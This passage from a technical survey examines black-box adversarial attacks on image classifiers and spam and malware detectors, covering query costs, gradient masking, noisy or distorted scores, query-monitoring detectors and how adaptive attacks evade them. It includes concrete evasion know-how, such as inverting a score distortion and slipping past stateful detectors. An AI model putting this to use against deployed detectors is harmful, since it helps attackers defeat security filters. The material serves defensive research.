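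Juuti and colleagues also compared the two approaches on four ImageNet networks. With at most 1,000 queries, finite differences never succeeded, while a version of the new attack succeeded 75% to 96% of the time, with a median of 11 to 14 queries. With up to 100,000 queries, finite differences succeeded 88% to 94% of the time. The best strategy, which succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, was to try the public networks first and use finite differences only when that failed. Finite differences are still useful on hard cases, but an attacker with good substitutes rarely needs to start with them.

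The substitutes did worst against Inception-v3, where only 12% of the pictures succeeded on the first query, compared with 47% to 58% for the other three networks. Juuti and colleagues attribute this to the resizing that Inception-v3 applies to every picture, which the attacker didn't know about. It may also be because the substitutes included networks related to the other three but none related to Inception-v3.

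Deployed services also change. Google's apparently became harder to fool between January and May 2019, though this evidence comes from one photograph of a skier. By March, the original attack picture no longer fooled the service. In January, the attack needed about 400 queries when each colour value could change by at most 0.05. By May, it needed about 500 queries and twice that limit.

### What limits an attacker in practice

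Query fees are a weak barrier to an attacker who uses queries efficiently. At Clarifai's price of $2.40 per thousand queries, the attack that sees only the top class and its score would cost about $113 per picture, and the one that needs 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500. Using fewer queries also saves time. If a service allows ten queries per second, 500 queries take under a minute and 2.7 million take just over three days.

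Testing files in the sandbox can take longer than querying the detector. For most files, Dang and colleagues needed up to 1,237 sandbox tests to attack PDFrate, at about 45 seconds each. Run one at a time, that many tests would take more than 15 hours, but they used 216 virtual machines in parallel, which cut the time to minutes. An attacker with one laptop would wait much longer, but the detector's owner can't see any of this testing.

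A detector's operator can see the queries sent to it, and queries containing malware incriminate the sender. In the scenario that Dang and colleagues describe, the attacker emails malicious files to their own account to see which ones get through. The mail provider can block the sender after a few rejected files. If it blocked senders after 50 rejections, an attack that needs over 400 queries would require new accounts. An altered photograph of skiers is not suspicious on its own, so the owner of an image service would have to notice a pattern across many queries.

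This protection disappears if the attacker can obtain the detector. Xu and colleagues assume that the owner doesn't react to the submitted files, and point out that this must be true when the attacker has the classifier offline. This may apply to a malware detector that runs on customers' computers. If it works without contacting its maker, an attacker can test any number of files without the maker seeing the failed attempts.

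## Can the owner hide more by masking gradients, distorting scores or watching queries?

An owner can make a classifier harder to attack by masking its gradient, distorting the scores it returns, or blocking customers whose queries look like an attack. These measures don't remove adversarial examples, but they make them harder to find, sometimes much harder, mainly for attackers who rely on the target's gradient, its exact scores or many similar queries. An attacker with a good substitute model doesn't need any of these.

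### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a classifier's gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Suppose the owner of the spam filter $g(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 - 3$ rounds both features to whole numbers before computing the score. The gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who follows it makes no change to the message, even with access to the whole model. Yet the message with 4 links and 2 known names still gets through if the spammer removes two links.

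The attacker has two easy ways to discover this. They can calculate the slopes ignoring the rounding, which gives the original $(2, -1)$. Or they can take a central difference with $h = 1$, which for links compares scores of 5 and 1 and gives a slope of exactly 2.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The paper distinguishes three kinds of masked gradient, which *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) summarizes along with some of the replies.

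| Kind | Cause | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | a step with no useful slope, such as rounding | replace the step with a smooth approximation |
| Exploding or vanishing | a very long computation, such as one network feeding another | use adversarial examples from another model |
| Stochastic | random changes to the input or the network | average over many random draws |

Finite-difference attacks often work despite gradient masking too, because they need only scores. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network on another network's probabilities in a way that leaves its output with almost no slope. Khan and colleagues used ZOO to attack distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and succeeded at least 99% of the time. ZOO's loss takes logarithms of the probabilities, which probably restores much of the lost slope, as it did with the spam filter's sigmoid.

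A masked gradient can look much like real robustness. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network with heavy noise added to its raw scores, then attacked it with exact gradients of two losses. One was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the probability of the correct class. The other was the gap between the correct class and its closest rival.

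| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack, cross-entropy | Accuracy under attack, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 0% | 0% |
| With noisy scores | 94.4% | 88.1% | 0% |
| With adversarial examples | 86.3% | 48.0% | 48.6% |

Training with noise hardly reduces ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under attack falls to zero when the attacker switches from cross-entropy to another loss. It looks far better than adversarial training only when the attack uses cross-entropy. Park and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy attack gets stuck at a local maximum. They also found that training pushed the correct class's raw score to about a hundred times the others. That would put its probability so close to 1 that cross-entropy hardly changes with the input, while the gap between raw scores still does. Adversarial examples from a substitute trained without noise also fooled the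 network easily.

Evaluators can detect some masking by comparing attacks. Anyone who has the model can run every black-box attack on it, so the best white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one. If it does, the gradient is probably misleading. This happened with a network that Papernot and colleagues trained on inputs with small adversarial changes. Examples made with a substitute model fooled it more often than examples made from its own gradient.

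### A random forest in place of the last layers

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, proposed a hybrid that has no gradient to follow. They train an image network, discard its last few layers, and train a random forest on the output of the remaining layers. With AlexNet as the image network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 83.4% to 82.7%. The following table gives the attack success rates.

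| Attack | AlexNet | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| White-box gradient attack | 100% | 0% |
| Examples made on the original AlexNet | 100% | 4.8% |
| ZOO | 89.7% | 5.4% |
| Substitute, changes up to 0.03 | 19.2% | 19.8% |
| Substitute, changes up to 0.1 | 47.2% | 44.9% |

We can learn little about robustness from the 0% in the first row, because an attack that needs a gradient can't run on a forest. The 4.8% in the second row is more informative, but the attack was weak. Ding and colleagues aimed for one particular wrong class and set the attack's safety margin to zero, so the attack stopped changing each example as soon as it fooled the original network. An attacker who relies on transfer would keep changing the example well past that point.

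The missing gradient doesn't seem to stop these examples from transferring. A forest has no gradient whichever layers it replaces, but when it replaced only those nearest the output, 36.9% of the examples fooled the AlexNet hybrid and 57.3% fooled a hybrid built on VGG-16, a larger network. Transfer may depend instead on how much the hybrid's decisions differ from the original network's.

Ding and colleagues ran ZOO with ten times as many iterations allowed against the hybrid as against AlexNet, but they don't report trying a longer difference step. A forest may need a longer step before extra iterations can help.

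The attacks that don't rely on small differences in the scores did about as well on the hybrid as on the original network. The substitute's success rates were almost identical on the two. Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, needed an average $L_2$ change of 5.87 on the hybrid and 4.58 on AlexNet. On MNIST the hybrid was easier to fool, with an average change of 11.1 compared with 16.6 for the original network. The Boundary Attack runs were short, at 100 steps per image, so none of these averages is close to the smallest possible change.

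None of these attacks was designed for a forest. Ding and colleagues mention the white-box method of Kantchelian and colleagues but set it aside because it handles regression trees and theirs are classification trees. This isn't a strong reason, since Kantchelian and colleagues also attacked a random forest classifier. The hybrid's remaining network layers still have gradients, so an attacker with the model could use a tree attack to work out which of the forest's inputs to change, then use the network's gradient to find pixels that produce those changes. Without such a test, the results show only that the hybrid makes some attacks harder.

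### Adding noise to scores

Random noise is a more direct obstacle to finite differences. Suppose the owner adds fresh noise with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ to every score. If $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the noise in two scores, the central difference becomes

$$\frac{g(x + he_i) - g(x - he_i)}{2h} + \frac{\eta_1 - \eta_2}{2h}$$

The two noise terms are independent, so their difference has variance $2s^2$. Dividing by $2h$ divides the variance by $4h^2$, which leaves

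$$\frac{2s^2}{4h^2} = \frac{s^2}{2h^2}$$

Halving the difference step $h$ therefore quadruples the variance. The attacker can divide the variance by $n$ by submitting each input $n$ times and averaging the scores, but this takes $2n$ queries per slope. A longer step also reduces the variance and takes no extra queries, but it increases the error from curvature, which is at most $Mh^2/6$. The table compares these options for $M = 1$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

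| $h$ | Queries per slope | Error from curvature, at most | Standard deviation from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.000000002 | 7.1 |
| 0.0001 | 200 | 0.000000002 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.00002 | 0.071 |
| 0.14 | 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0051 |
| 0.14 | 200 | 0.0033 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.042 | 0.0014 |

The step that minimizes the sum of the two squared errors is

$$h = \left(\frac{3s}{M\sqrt{n}}\right)^{1/3}$$

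With one query per input, the best step is 0.14. The formula is the same as for rounded scores, with the noise in place of the rounding error. Lengthening the step from ZOO's usual 0.0001 to 0.14 reduces the noise as much as averaging about two million scores per input would. Even if the attacker uses the best step for each number of queries, making the total error ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many queries.

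Khan and colleagues found that noise with a variance of 0.000001 stopped ZOO on small images, and averaging 10, 50 or 100 scores didn't help the attack. This roughly matches the formula's prediction for a step of 0.0001, where averaging 100 scores still leaves a standard deviation of 0.71 in the estimated slope.

Taking logarithms amplifies the noise in the attacker's measurements. Noise of size $s$ in a probability $p$ becomes noise of about $s/p$ in its logarithm, so noise of 0.001 in a probability of 0.01 becomes about 0.1. If the probability is smaller than the noise, the returned value may be negative and have no logarithm. An attacker should therefore average the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

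Two other attacks held up better than ZOO when Park and colleagues tested them on 100 ImageNet pictures. One was the random-direction attack of Ilyas and colleagues, and the other was Bandits, which refines its previous gradient estimate.

| Variance of noise | Standard deviation | Random directions | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 73% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2% | 7% |
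| 0.0576 | 0.24 | 1% | 6% |

The random-direction attack succeeded on almost three-quarters of the pictures even when the noise had a hundred times the variance that stopped ZOO, probably because the attack changes every pixel at once. On an image with 268,203 pixel values, this typically changes the score about 500 times as much as changing one value by a similar amount, while the noise stays the same.

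The noise that stopped these attacks is large enough to affect ordinary customers. If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each reverses their order about 8% of the time. Khan and colleagues' formula for this risk gives practically zero because it divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the risk really is negligible, but that level of noise stopped neither attack in the table.

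Park and colleagues also tried to help ZOO overcome the noise by lengthening its step. This raised its success slightly on an MNIST network with noise of variance 0.01, but greatly reduced it on the same network without noise. At that variance, the formula gives a best step of 0.67, or two-thirds of a pixel's range, so there may be no good step for measuring pixels one at a time. Switching ZOO from Adam, its usual update rule, to its version of Newton's method helped more. With that change, an attacker who averaged several scores per input succeeded despite the noise. Averaging therefore failed in 2019 partly because of the attack's settings.

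Khan and colleagues concede that noise in the output doesn't stop white-box attacks or adversarial examples transferred from another model. They write that defending against transfer will require changes to how people design and train models. Noise makes queries less informative but doesn't move the decision boundary.

### Distorting scores without randomness

Averaging repeated queries doesn't help an attacker if the same input always gets the same score, so some defences distort scores in a fixed way. A 2022 method called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) changes the gap between the top two scores. In its simplest form, it divides the possible gaps into intervals and reverses their order within each one. With intervals of length 6, true gaps of 5, 4 and 3 are reported as 1, 2 and 3. An attacker moving towards the boundary therefore sees the gap grow and turns back.

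The obvious reply is to look for larger gaps instead. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, designed a distortion that misleads attackers in both directions. Let $m$ be the true gap, $b$ the nearest multiple of $\tau$ at or below it, and $r = m - b$. The service returns one of two values:

$$b + c\tau + (1 - c)r \qquad \text{or} \qquad b + c\tau - cr$$

The choice depends on which of many narrow strips $r$ falls into. In the main experiments, $\tau = 6$ and $c = 0.3$, and the formula alternates every 0.12.

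| True gap | Returned gap |
|---|---|
| 3.05 | 0.885 |
| 2.95 | 3.865 |
| 2.80 | 0.960 |
| 1.00 | 2.500 |

The service never changes the label, but it reports a true gap of 3.05 as 0.885. Every input with a smaller positive gap appears worse to the attacker, so an attack that accepts only apparent improvements stops there unless it can cross the boundary in a single move.

Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks had classified correctly. They used Square Attack with 2,500 queries and changes of up to 0.05, along with three variants meant to escape such traps. The table gives the accuracy of one network, WideResNet-50, under each attack.

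| Attack accepts | No defence | AAA, simplest form | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| only improvements | 1.6% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| worse results half the time | 36.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| worse results, but less and less often | 58.1% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| increases instead of decreases, when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 71.9% |

The worst result for the dashed line is 60.9%, compared with 22.2% for AAA. But the attack variant that produced the 60.9% left even an undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. The defence may look strong here because the attacks that could escape its traps were weak.

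None of the variants includes a step to undo the distortion, although this is easy for anyone who knows $\tau$ and $c$. Within each interval, the two formulas produce returned gaps in separate ranges. With the settings above, values below 1.8 come from the falling formula and values above 1.8 from the rising one. A returned gap of 0.885 must therefore come from a true gap of $(1.8 - 0.885)/0.3 = 3.05$. The attacker doesn't need to know where the strips are. After this correction, the scores are as useful for finite differences as they were before the defence.

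The protection therefore depends on keeping two numbers secret, and an outsider might be able to estimate them. Short finite differences within a strip give either 0.7 or −0.3 times the true slope, so the ratio of the slopes measured in neighbouring strips would reveal $c$. Fu and colleagues don't report testing this. They tried Bandits in initial tests but found it too weak to give meaningful results, and published no figures for it. They also note that their defence has no effect on label-only attacks.

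For each query, Javeri and colleagues' defence, gradient confusion, calculates the gradient of the model's scores with respect to the input. It then looks for a different set of probabilities that would point an attacker as far as possible from the true direction, while keeping the same top class and limiting the total change to the probabilities. The table shows how often attacks with at most 1,000 queries succeeded on a CIFAR-10 network.

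| Attack | No defence | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits, $L_2$ | 82.7% | 0.9% |
| Bandits, $L_\infty$ | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| SignHunter, $L_\infty$ | 99.0% | 14.5% |
| Square, $L_2$ | 87.8% | 4.2% |
| Square, $L_\infty$ | 99.4% | 30.7% |

These reductions are large, and Bandits relies on differences between scores, so this defence has at least been tested against the kind of attack it is meant to stop. It is less clear why it works so well. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten pictures, the direction implied by the altered scores was on average about 25° to 28° from the true one. A small step 28° off still achieves 88% of the possible improvement, and one 50° off, a typical angle on ImageNet, achieves 64%. Such angles would slow an attack that follows gradients, but wouldn't stop it. Other irregularities in the altered scores, or the limit of 1,000 queries, may account for much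 of the protection.

Javeri and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet network. One averages ten answers to the same query, which cannot help against a defence with no randomness, and it succeeded 24.0% of the time. The other reverses direction when it gets stuck, and it succeeded 30.1% of the time. Ordinary Square Attack with an $L_\infty$ limit succeeded 33.8% of the time on the same type of network, so if the adaptive tests used the same limit, neither adaptation strengthened the attack. Both attacks come from earlier work on other defences, and neither exploits the way this defence computes its answers.

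The defence distorts the scores that customers use. On ImageNet, the returned probabilities differed from the true ones by an average of 0.58, summed over all classes. With two classes, a change of that size would turn 0.90 and 0.10 into 0.61 and 0.39. Each answer also takes about 15% longer. The method needs the model's gradient, so an owner can't use it directly on a random forest.

### Watching for similar queries

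Finite differences leave a recognizable trail, because the attacker has to submit many nearly identical inputs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for this trail instead of judging each input separately:

1. Store each customer's recent queries.
2. Convert every image to a short list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar images similar lists.
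3. For each new query, calculate its average distance from the most similar stored queries.
4. If the average is below a threshold, treat the query as part of an attack and cancel the account.

The network in step 2 makes the detector harder to evade. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can change almost every pixel, so a comparison of raw pixels would miss the similarity. Chen and colleagues report that their detector also withstood query blinding, in which the attacker disguises each query so that it looks ordinary but still reveals what the attacker needs.

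The protection from a query monitor can be measured by how many accounts an attacker loses before finding an adversarial example. If opening an account requires a new credit card or phone number, each lost account is harder to replace. The monitor doesn't alter the classifier, so an attacker with enough accounts can still succeed.

Watching queries may also flag honest customers. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images. At that rate, a customer who submits 1,000 unrelated pictures has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so cancelling accounts after a single flag would be too harsh. The researchers acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. False alarms could be harder to avoid with tabular data, because a fraud detector with 20 features probably receives many nearly identical payments from honest customers. The experiments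 covered only images.

*Blacklight* (2020) points out that this detector had run only on small images. The detector also cleared its memory after each detection, so it caught only a small share of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. *Blacklight* instead compares compact fingerprints of the pixels, which makes the search through past queries much faster. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences of this kind cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

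Detection was much less successful against an attacker who adapted to it. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes an attack that first sends test queries to learn how the detector works, then chooses later queries that advance the attack without being rejected. This raised success rates against recent detectors, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100% on several data sets.

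A detector that rejects queries openly helps this kind of attacker, who can learn from each rejection. The attacker can lengthen the difference steps until the detector accepts the queries, though this makes the slope estimates somewhat less accurate. Chen and colleagues had suggested waiting a random number of queries before banning an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query was detected. This would make the detector's rule harder to learn, and the attacker would lose an account with each attempt. Feng's results are therefore most damaging for services that reject a query but let the customer continue.

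Work on better detectors has continued. *AdvQDet* (2024) criticizes the trade-offs in earlier systems and proposes another way to train the part that judges similarity. Fu and colleagues treat monitoring as a complement to distorted scores because it limits how many queries an attacker can make. They cite two detectors from 2025, *Query Provenance Analysis* and *Mind the Gap*, which examine how queries develop from one another. An owner choosing a detector should give more weight to its results against attacks designed to defeat it than to its results against standard attacks, since Blacklight had done extremely well against the standard ones.

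A query monitor cannot detect an attack that the attacker prepares offline on a substitute model. Chen and colleagues therefore combine their monitor with a network trained on adversarial examples from several other networks, which makes transferred examples less likely to succeed. They still need the monitor to catch attacks that use queries, because such training does little against them, as Bhagoji and colleagues found when they attacked a network trained this way with finite differences.

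## What is the general argument against relying on secrecy, and where does it fail?

The general argument is that hiding a classifier's internals makes attacks more expensive but doesn't remove the weakness they exploit. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an input has an adversarial example depends only on which outputs the classifier gives for which inputs, not on how it computes them.
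2. Anyone who uses the classifier can observe those outputs.
3. The outputs are enough to find an adversarial example at an affordable cost.
4. Hiding the internals therefore changes the cost of an attack, not whether one exists.

The conclusion, as worded, depends only on the first premise. The other two determine how much harder secrecy makes the attack. It adds little difficulty if both hold, but if either fails, there may be adversarial examples that are too hard for anyone to find in practice, which for the owner is nearly as good as having none.

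### What would make each premise false?

If the owner of the spam filter encrypts its weights, every message keeps the same score, so the message with 4 links and 2 known names still gets through once the spammer removes two links. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about gradient masking.

The first premise assumes the attacker faces one fixed function. An owner could instead choose at random between two filters for each message, and a message that evades only one would get through half the time. The owner could also retrain the filter every week, so that some adversarial examples stop working before the attacker uses them. But these measures change what the classifier does rather than only hiding it.

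The second premise fails when the attacker can't see the result. A bank may let a suspicious payment go through and investigate it days later, and a spam filter may discard a message without telling the sender. The spammer can get round this by sending test messages to an account of their own, at the risk of being blocked. Even an attacker who sees no outputs can make adversarial examples on a substitute model, so hiding the outputs blocks only attacks that rely on querying the classifier itself.

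The third premise depends on what the attacker stands to gain and on how hard the search is. An owner can easily overestimate the difficulty. In 2013, the designers of Hidost, a PDF detector with a radial kernel, suggested that it resisted evasion because its features lay behind a complicated transformation that is hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reject this explanation. The designers had used an attack suited to linear classifiers, and a better attack doesn't have to invert the transformation, because the gradient shows which features to change.

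### What could serve as a classifier's key?

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to have a secret, as long as the secret is a key and not the design. Carlini and colleagues apply this to classifiers, requiring that the secret be easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system.

The parts of an ordinary classifier do badly on both. Replacing the parameters means retraining, and a model retrained on the same data may share many of the old one's adversarial examples. An attacker can also extract a linear model's parameters with one query per parameter. The training data and features are even harder to replace. Adding a fixed list of random numbers to the scores is no better, as Carlini and colleagues note, because an attacker who knows what the scores should be can find the numbers by subtraction.

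Even a secret that meets both conditions may be useless. Suppose the spam filter first multiplies the number of links by 4 and the number of known names by 0.5, and keeps these two numbers secret. It then gives the results weights of 0.5 and −2:

$$0.5(4x_1) - 2(0.5x_2) - 3 = 2x_1 - x_2 - 3$$

The owner can quickly replace the key by choosing new multipliers and adjusting the weights to match. Queries can't reveal the key, because every such key gives the same scores. But the attacker doesn't need it, because finite differences still give the slopes, 2 and −1, and those are enough to evade the filter.

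The main difference from encryption is that an attacker who can't read a well-encrypted message without the key may still fool a classifier without its key, by finding one input that gets the wrong label. A classifier's key therefore has to stay secret and also make such inputs harder to find.

Several proposed defences for image classifiers try to follow Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing the method and hiding only the key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) transforms each input with a secret key before classifying it. The transformation doesn't depend on the training data, so an attacker can't learn it from that data. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) gives each class a secret code and adds an "adversarial" outcome to the usual ten classes.

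Such keys are slow to replace. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), a new key requires retraining the model. The paper also assumes that the attacker never sees an output computed with the correct key. This assumption excludes the usual black-box attack, because a public service would use the correct key for every customer.

*Sitatapatra* (2019), which builds keys into the layers of a network, has a more modest aim. An attacker who can observe one system's inputs and outputs can still construct adversarial examples for it, but they should fail on a system with a different key. This would stop an attacker from developing an example on one device and using it on thousands. The paper concedes that giving every unit its own key would be impractical for products that sell for a few dollars. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet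 by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) makes keyed models easier to train, which may help, but the owner still has to train one model per key.

Fresh randomness is a better candidate for a secret. Carlini and colleagues accept random numbers as a legitimate secret if the owner draws new ones for each query and the attacker knows their distribution. The owner replaces the numbers automatically, and knowing old ones doesn't help an attacker predict new ones. But an attacker can often reduce the effect of the randomness by averaging it out or taking a longer difference step.

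### Hiding whether a model is defended

*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle. It argues that the principle gives attackers an advantage by letting them probe a system freely, while the defender has to guard against every possible attack. A defender might reduce that advantage by keeping the attacker uncertain.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum measured one such advantage in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image networks. Some of the networks were "defended", meaning built or trained to resist adversarial examples. The attacker sends no queries and must choose between a defended and an undefended substitute. The table shows the average error rates on CIFAR-10.

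| Hidden network | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |

Attackers did better when their substitute model was the same kind as the target. An attacker who wrongly assumes that a network is undefended achieves very little, so the owner of a defended network has a reason to keep the defense secret.

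Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice as a game to find out how much this secret protects against an attacker who thinks ahead. The next table gives the error rate on ImageNet under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM. A higher rate favors the attacker.

| Attacker's substitute | Owner uses an undefended network | Owner uses a defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

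In the Nash game, neither side sees the other's choice. If the owner always used a defended network, the attacker would use a defended substitute and get 36.41%. The owner could then lower this to 34.84% by switching to an undefended network, but the attacker would respond with an undefended substitute and get 58.16%. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both sides have to randomize. The owner's best probability $q$ of using an undefended network makes the attacker's two options equally good:

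$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

This gives $q = 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%.

In the Stackelberg game, the owner chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The owner's best option is then a defended network with an error rate of 36.41%. Disclosure raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

Across the nine attacks and two sets of images, disclosure made the owner worse off in 11 of 18 cases, but only by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, disclosure lost the owner just 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. In the table above, hiding the defence gains the owner 6.4 points against an attacker who wrongly uses an undefended substitute, but only about a third of a point against one who plays the game well.

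The owner doesn't need to hide the policy to get this benefit. With $q = 0.215$, both kinds of substitute give the attacker 36.07%, so the owner could publish the probability and hide only which network is in use. This is close to what Kerckhoffs recommended, with the random choice as the key. But this key has only two values, and an attacker who can submit two images can try one made with each kind of substitute.

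Fenaux and colleagues leave out attacks that use queries, arguing that an owner can limit the number of queries. Such a limit is less reassuring now that some attacks need only a few hundred queries or fewer. They also tested only image networks, so we don't know how much secrecy helps SVMs and forests.

### Hiding random choices inside an ensemble

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, designed a classifier around a secret that behaves more like a cryptographic key. It works as follows:

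1. Split the classes at random into two groups, for example cats, ships and frogs against everything else.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. Repeat with new random splits until there are $M$ two-group classifiers. Each class now has a code, which lists the group it belongs to in each split.
4. To classify an input, run all $M$ classifiers and find the class whose code is closest to their answers.
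5. Return that class if fewer than a fraction $r$ of the answers disagree with its code. Otherwise, decline to answer.

The training data and method are public, and only the splits are secret. With 100 classifiers and $r = 0.1$, the ensemble returns "cat" only if at most nine answers disagree with the code for cats. The codes for cats and dogs differ in about 50 places, so to change the output from "cat" to "dog", an attacker must change at least $50 - 9 - 9 = 32$ answers without knowing what any classifier was trained to separate.

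The security proof works as many proofs in cryptography do, by showing that anyone who can break the whole system could also solve a simpler problem that seems hard. Here the simpler problem is to find one perturbation that fools almost every classifier that a random split could produce, given that the split separates the original class from the target class. Let $\delta$ be the chance that the best such perturbation fails on a randomly chosen classifier. If $\delta/2$ is greater than $r$, the attacker's success rate against the ensemble is less than

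$$e^{-2M(\delta/2 - r)^2}$$

With $M = 100$ and $r = 0.1$, this gives:

| Chance of failing on one classifier ($\delta$) | Upper limit on success against the ensemble |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 13.5% |
| 0.3 | 60.7% |
| 0.2 | no limit |

More classifiers strengthen the guarantee. With 1,000 classifiers, the limit for $\delta = 0.3$ drops to 0.7%. The proof seems to establish these limits only for one chosen wrong class. To cover every wrong class, the limit should be multiplied by the number of other classes, a factor the proof includes at first but later drops. With ten classes, this would raise the 1.1% limit to about 10%.

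Nobody has proved that $\delta$ is large enough, so Shi and colleagues tested whether it is on CIFAR-10. They trained 40 classifiers on random splits and attacked them with examples made on an ordinary network. For most pairs of classes, the perturbations failed often enough to support the assumption. Frogs were the exception, because many perturbations designed to make the network see a frog also worked on most of the classifiers. Each classifier had apparently learned to recognize frogs separately, whatever else was in their group.

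The proof also covers only attackers who choose all their queries before seeing any answers. Finite-difference attacks and HopSkipJump choose each batch of queries using earlier answers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Shi and colleagues tested a substitute attack with ten rounds of queries and report that the defence did well when $r$ was small, although they counted every refusal to answer as a success.

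Even for a single round, one step of the proof looks doubtful. The step is the claim that a query almost never reveals anything about an individual classifier, because the ensemble's decision almost never depends on just one of them. This claim relies on the assumption that the classifiers' answers are unrelated to the codes, but the answers are supposed to match a code. An attacker could train similar classifiers on the public data and look for inputs that about 10% of them get wrong. On such an input, there is about a 13% chance that a single classifier decides whether the ensemble gives an answer.

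The scheme has a more basic limitation in many uses of SVMs and forests, where there are only two classes and so only one way to split them. A spam filter, for example, can only separate spam from everything else. The attacker already knows that split, so there is nothing to keep secret.

### How many queries must an attacker make?

The third premise would fail if every attack on a classifier needed too many queries. The experiments in earlier sections show only how many queries particular attacks used. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) prove lower bounds on the number of queries that any possible attack needs.

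The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the distribution of the data and the training method, but not the training set. The attacker asks yes-or-no queries and then has to commit to a perturbation for every possible input. The attack succeeds if these perturbations cause at least half as many errors as an attacker with the whole model could cause.

Consider all the classifiers that different training sets could have produced, and suppose that no single plan succeeds against more than a share $s$ of them. An attacker who asks $q$ queries can receive at most $2^q$ different sequences of answers, and so has at most $2^q$ plans to choose from. Together, these plans succeed against at most a share $2^q s$ of the classifiers. If the attacker is to succeed with probability $1 - \kappa$, then

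$$q \geq \log_2 \frac{1 - \kappa}{s}$$

An attacker needs more queries when the decision boundary is harder to predict. If each plan works on at most one classifier in a million, for example, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. To force the attacker to make at least 1,000 queries, the owner would need $s$ to be around $10^{-301}$.

Głuch and Urbanke show that this can depend heavily on the type of classifier. In their example, the two classes lie on parallel line segments. The boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier depends only on nearby training examples, so an attacker who locates it in one place learns little about where it lies further along. The number of queries the attacker needs therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. A linear classifier has a straight boundary, which the attacker can reconstruct from two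 points. Each query halves the search range for a point, so ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the original range. About 20 queries are therefore enough, regardless of the number of training examples.

In the special case of a linear SVM, hiding the classifier adds no protection if there are enough training examples. The SVM then puts the boundary midway between the segments, too far from either for the small perturbations allowed to cross it.

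Głuch and Urbanke prove nothing about random forests. A forest's boundary also depends on local groups of training examples, and its training adds more random choices, so forests may be closer to the nearest-neighbour classifier than to the linear one. This would fit the finding that forests are harder to copy than linear models. But a forest's trees share much of their data, and we can't tell from this theorem alone how large the limit would be.

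A high limit might still not protect a particular input. The theorem assumes an attacker who prepares a plan for all inputs and then stops querying. A spammer with one message needs to know only the boundary near that message, and can keep querying until the message gets through. Głuch and Urbanke mention this as a separate question. Their result is more relevant to substitutes, where the attacker also learns first and attacks later, than to finite differences on a single input.

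The guarantees they can prove for more realistic classifiers are also small. One of their theorems shows that, under certain conditions, the more accurate a classifier is, the more queries an attacker needs. They discuss a network whose estimated error rate on an artificial task is $10^{-20}$, though a fully informed attacker could make it err half the time. Even if this network met the theorem's conditions as well as possible, the theorem would guarantee only that an attacker needs about 64 queries. The third premise can therefore fail in principle, but no one has yet proved that it fails for the kinds of classifier that companies use.

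### Secrecy as an added cost

Biggio and Roli include secrecy among the legitimate defences, next to methods that make the classifier itself more robust. They list four ways to use it. Each has a weakness that earlier experiments revealed:

| Use of secrecy | How an attacker may get round it |
|---|---|
| Collect training data at varying times and places | gather similar data for a substitute |
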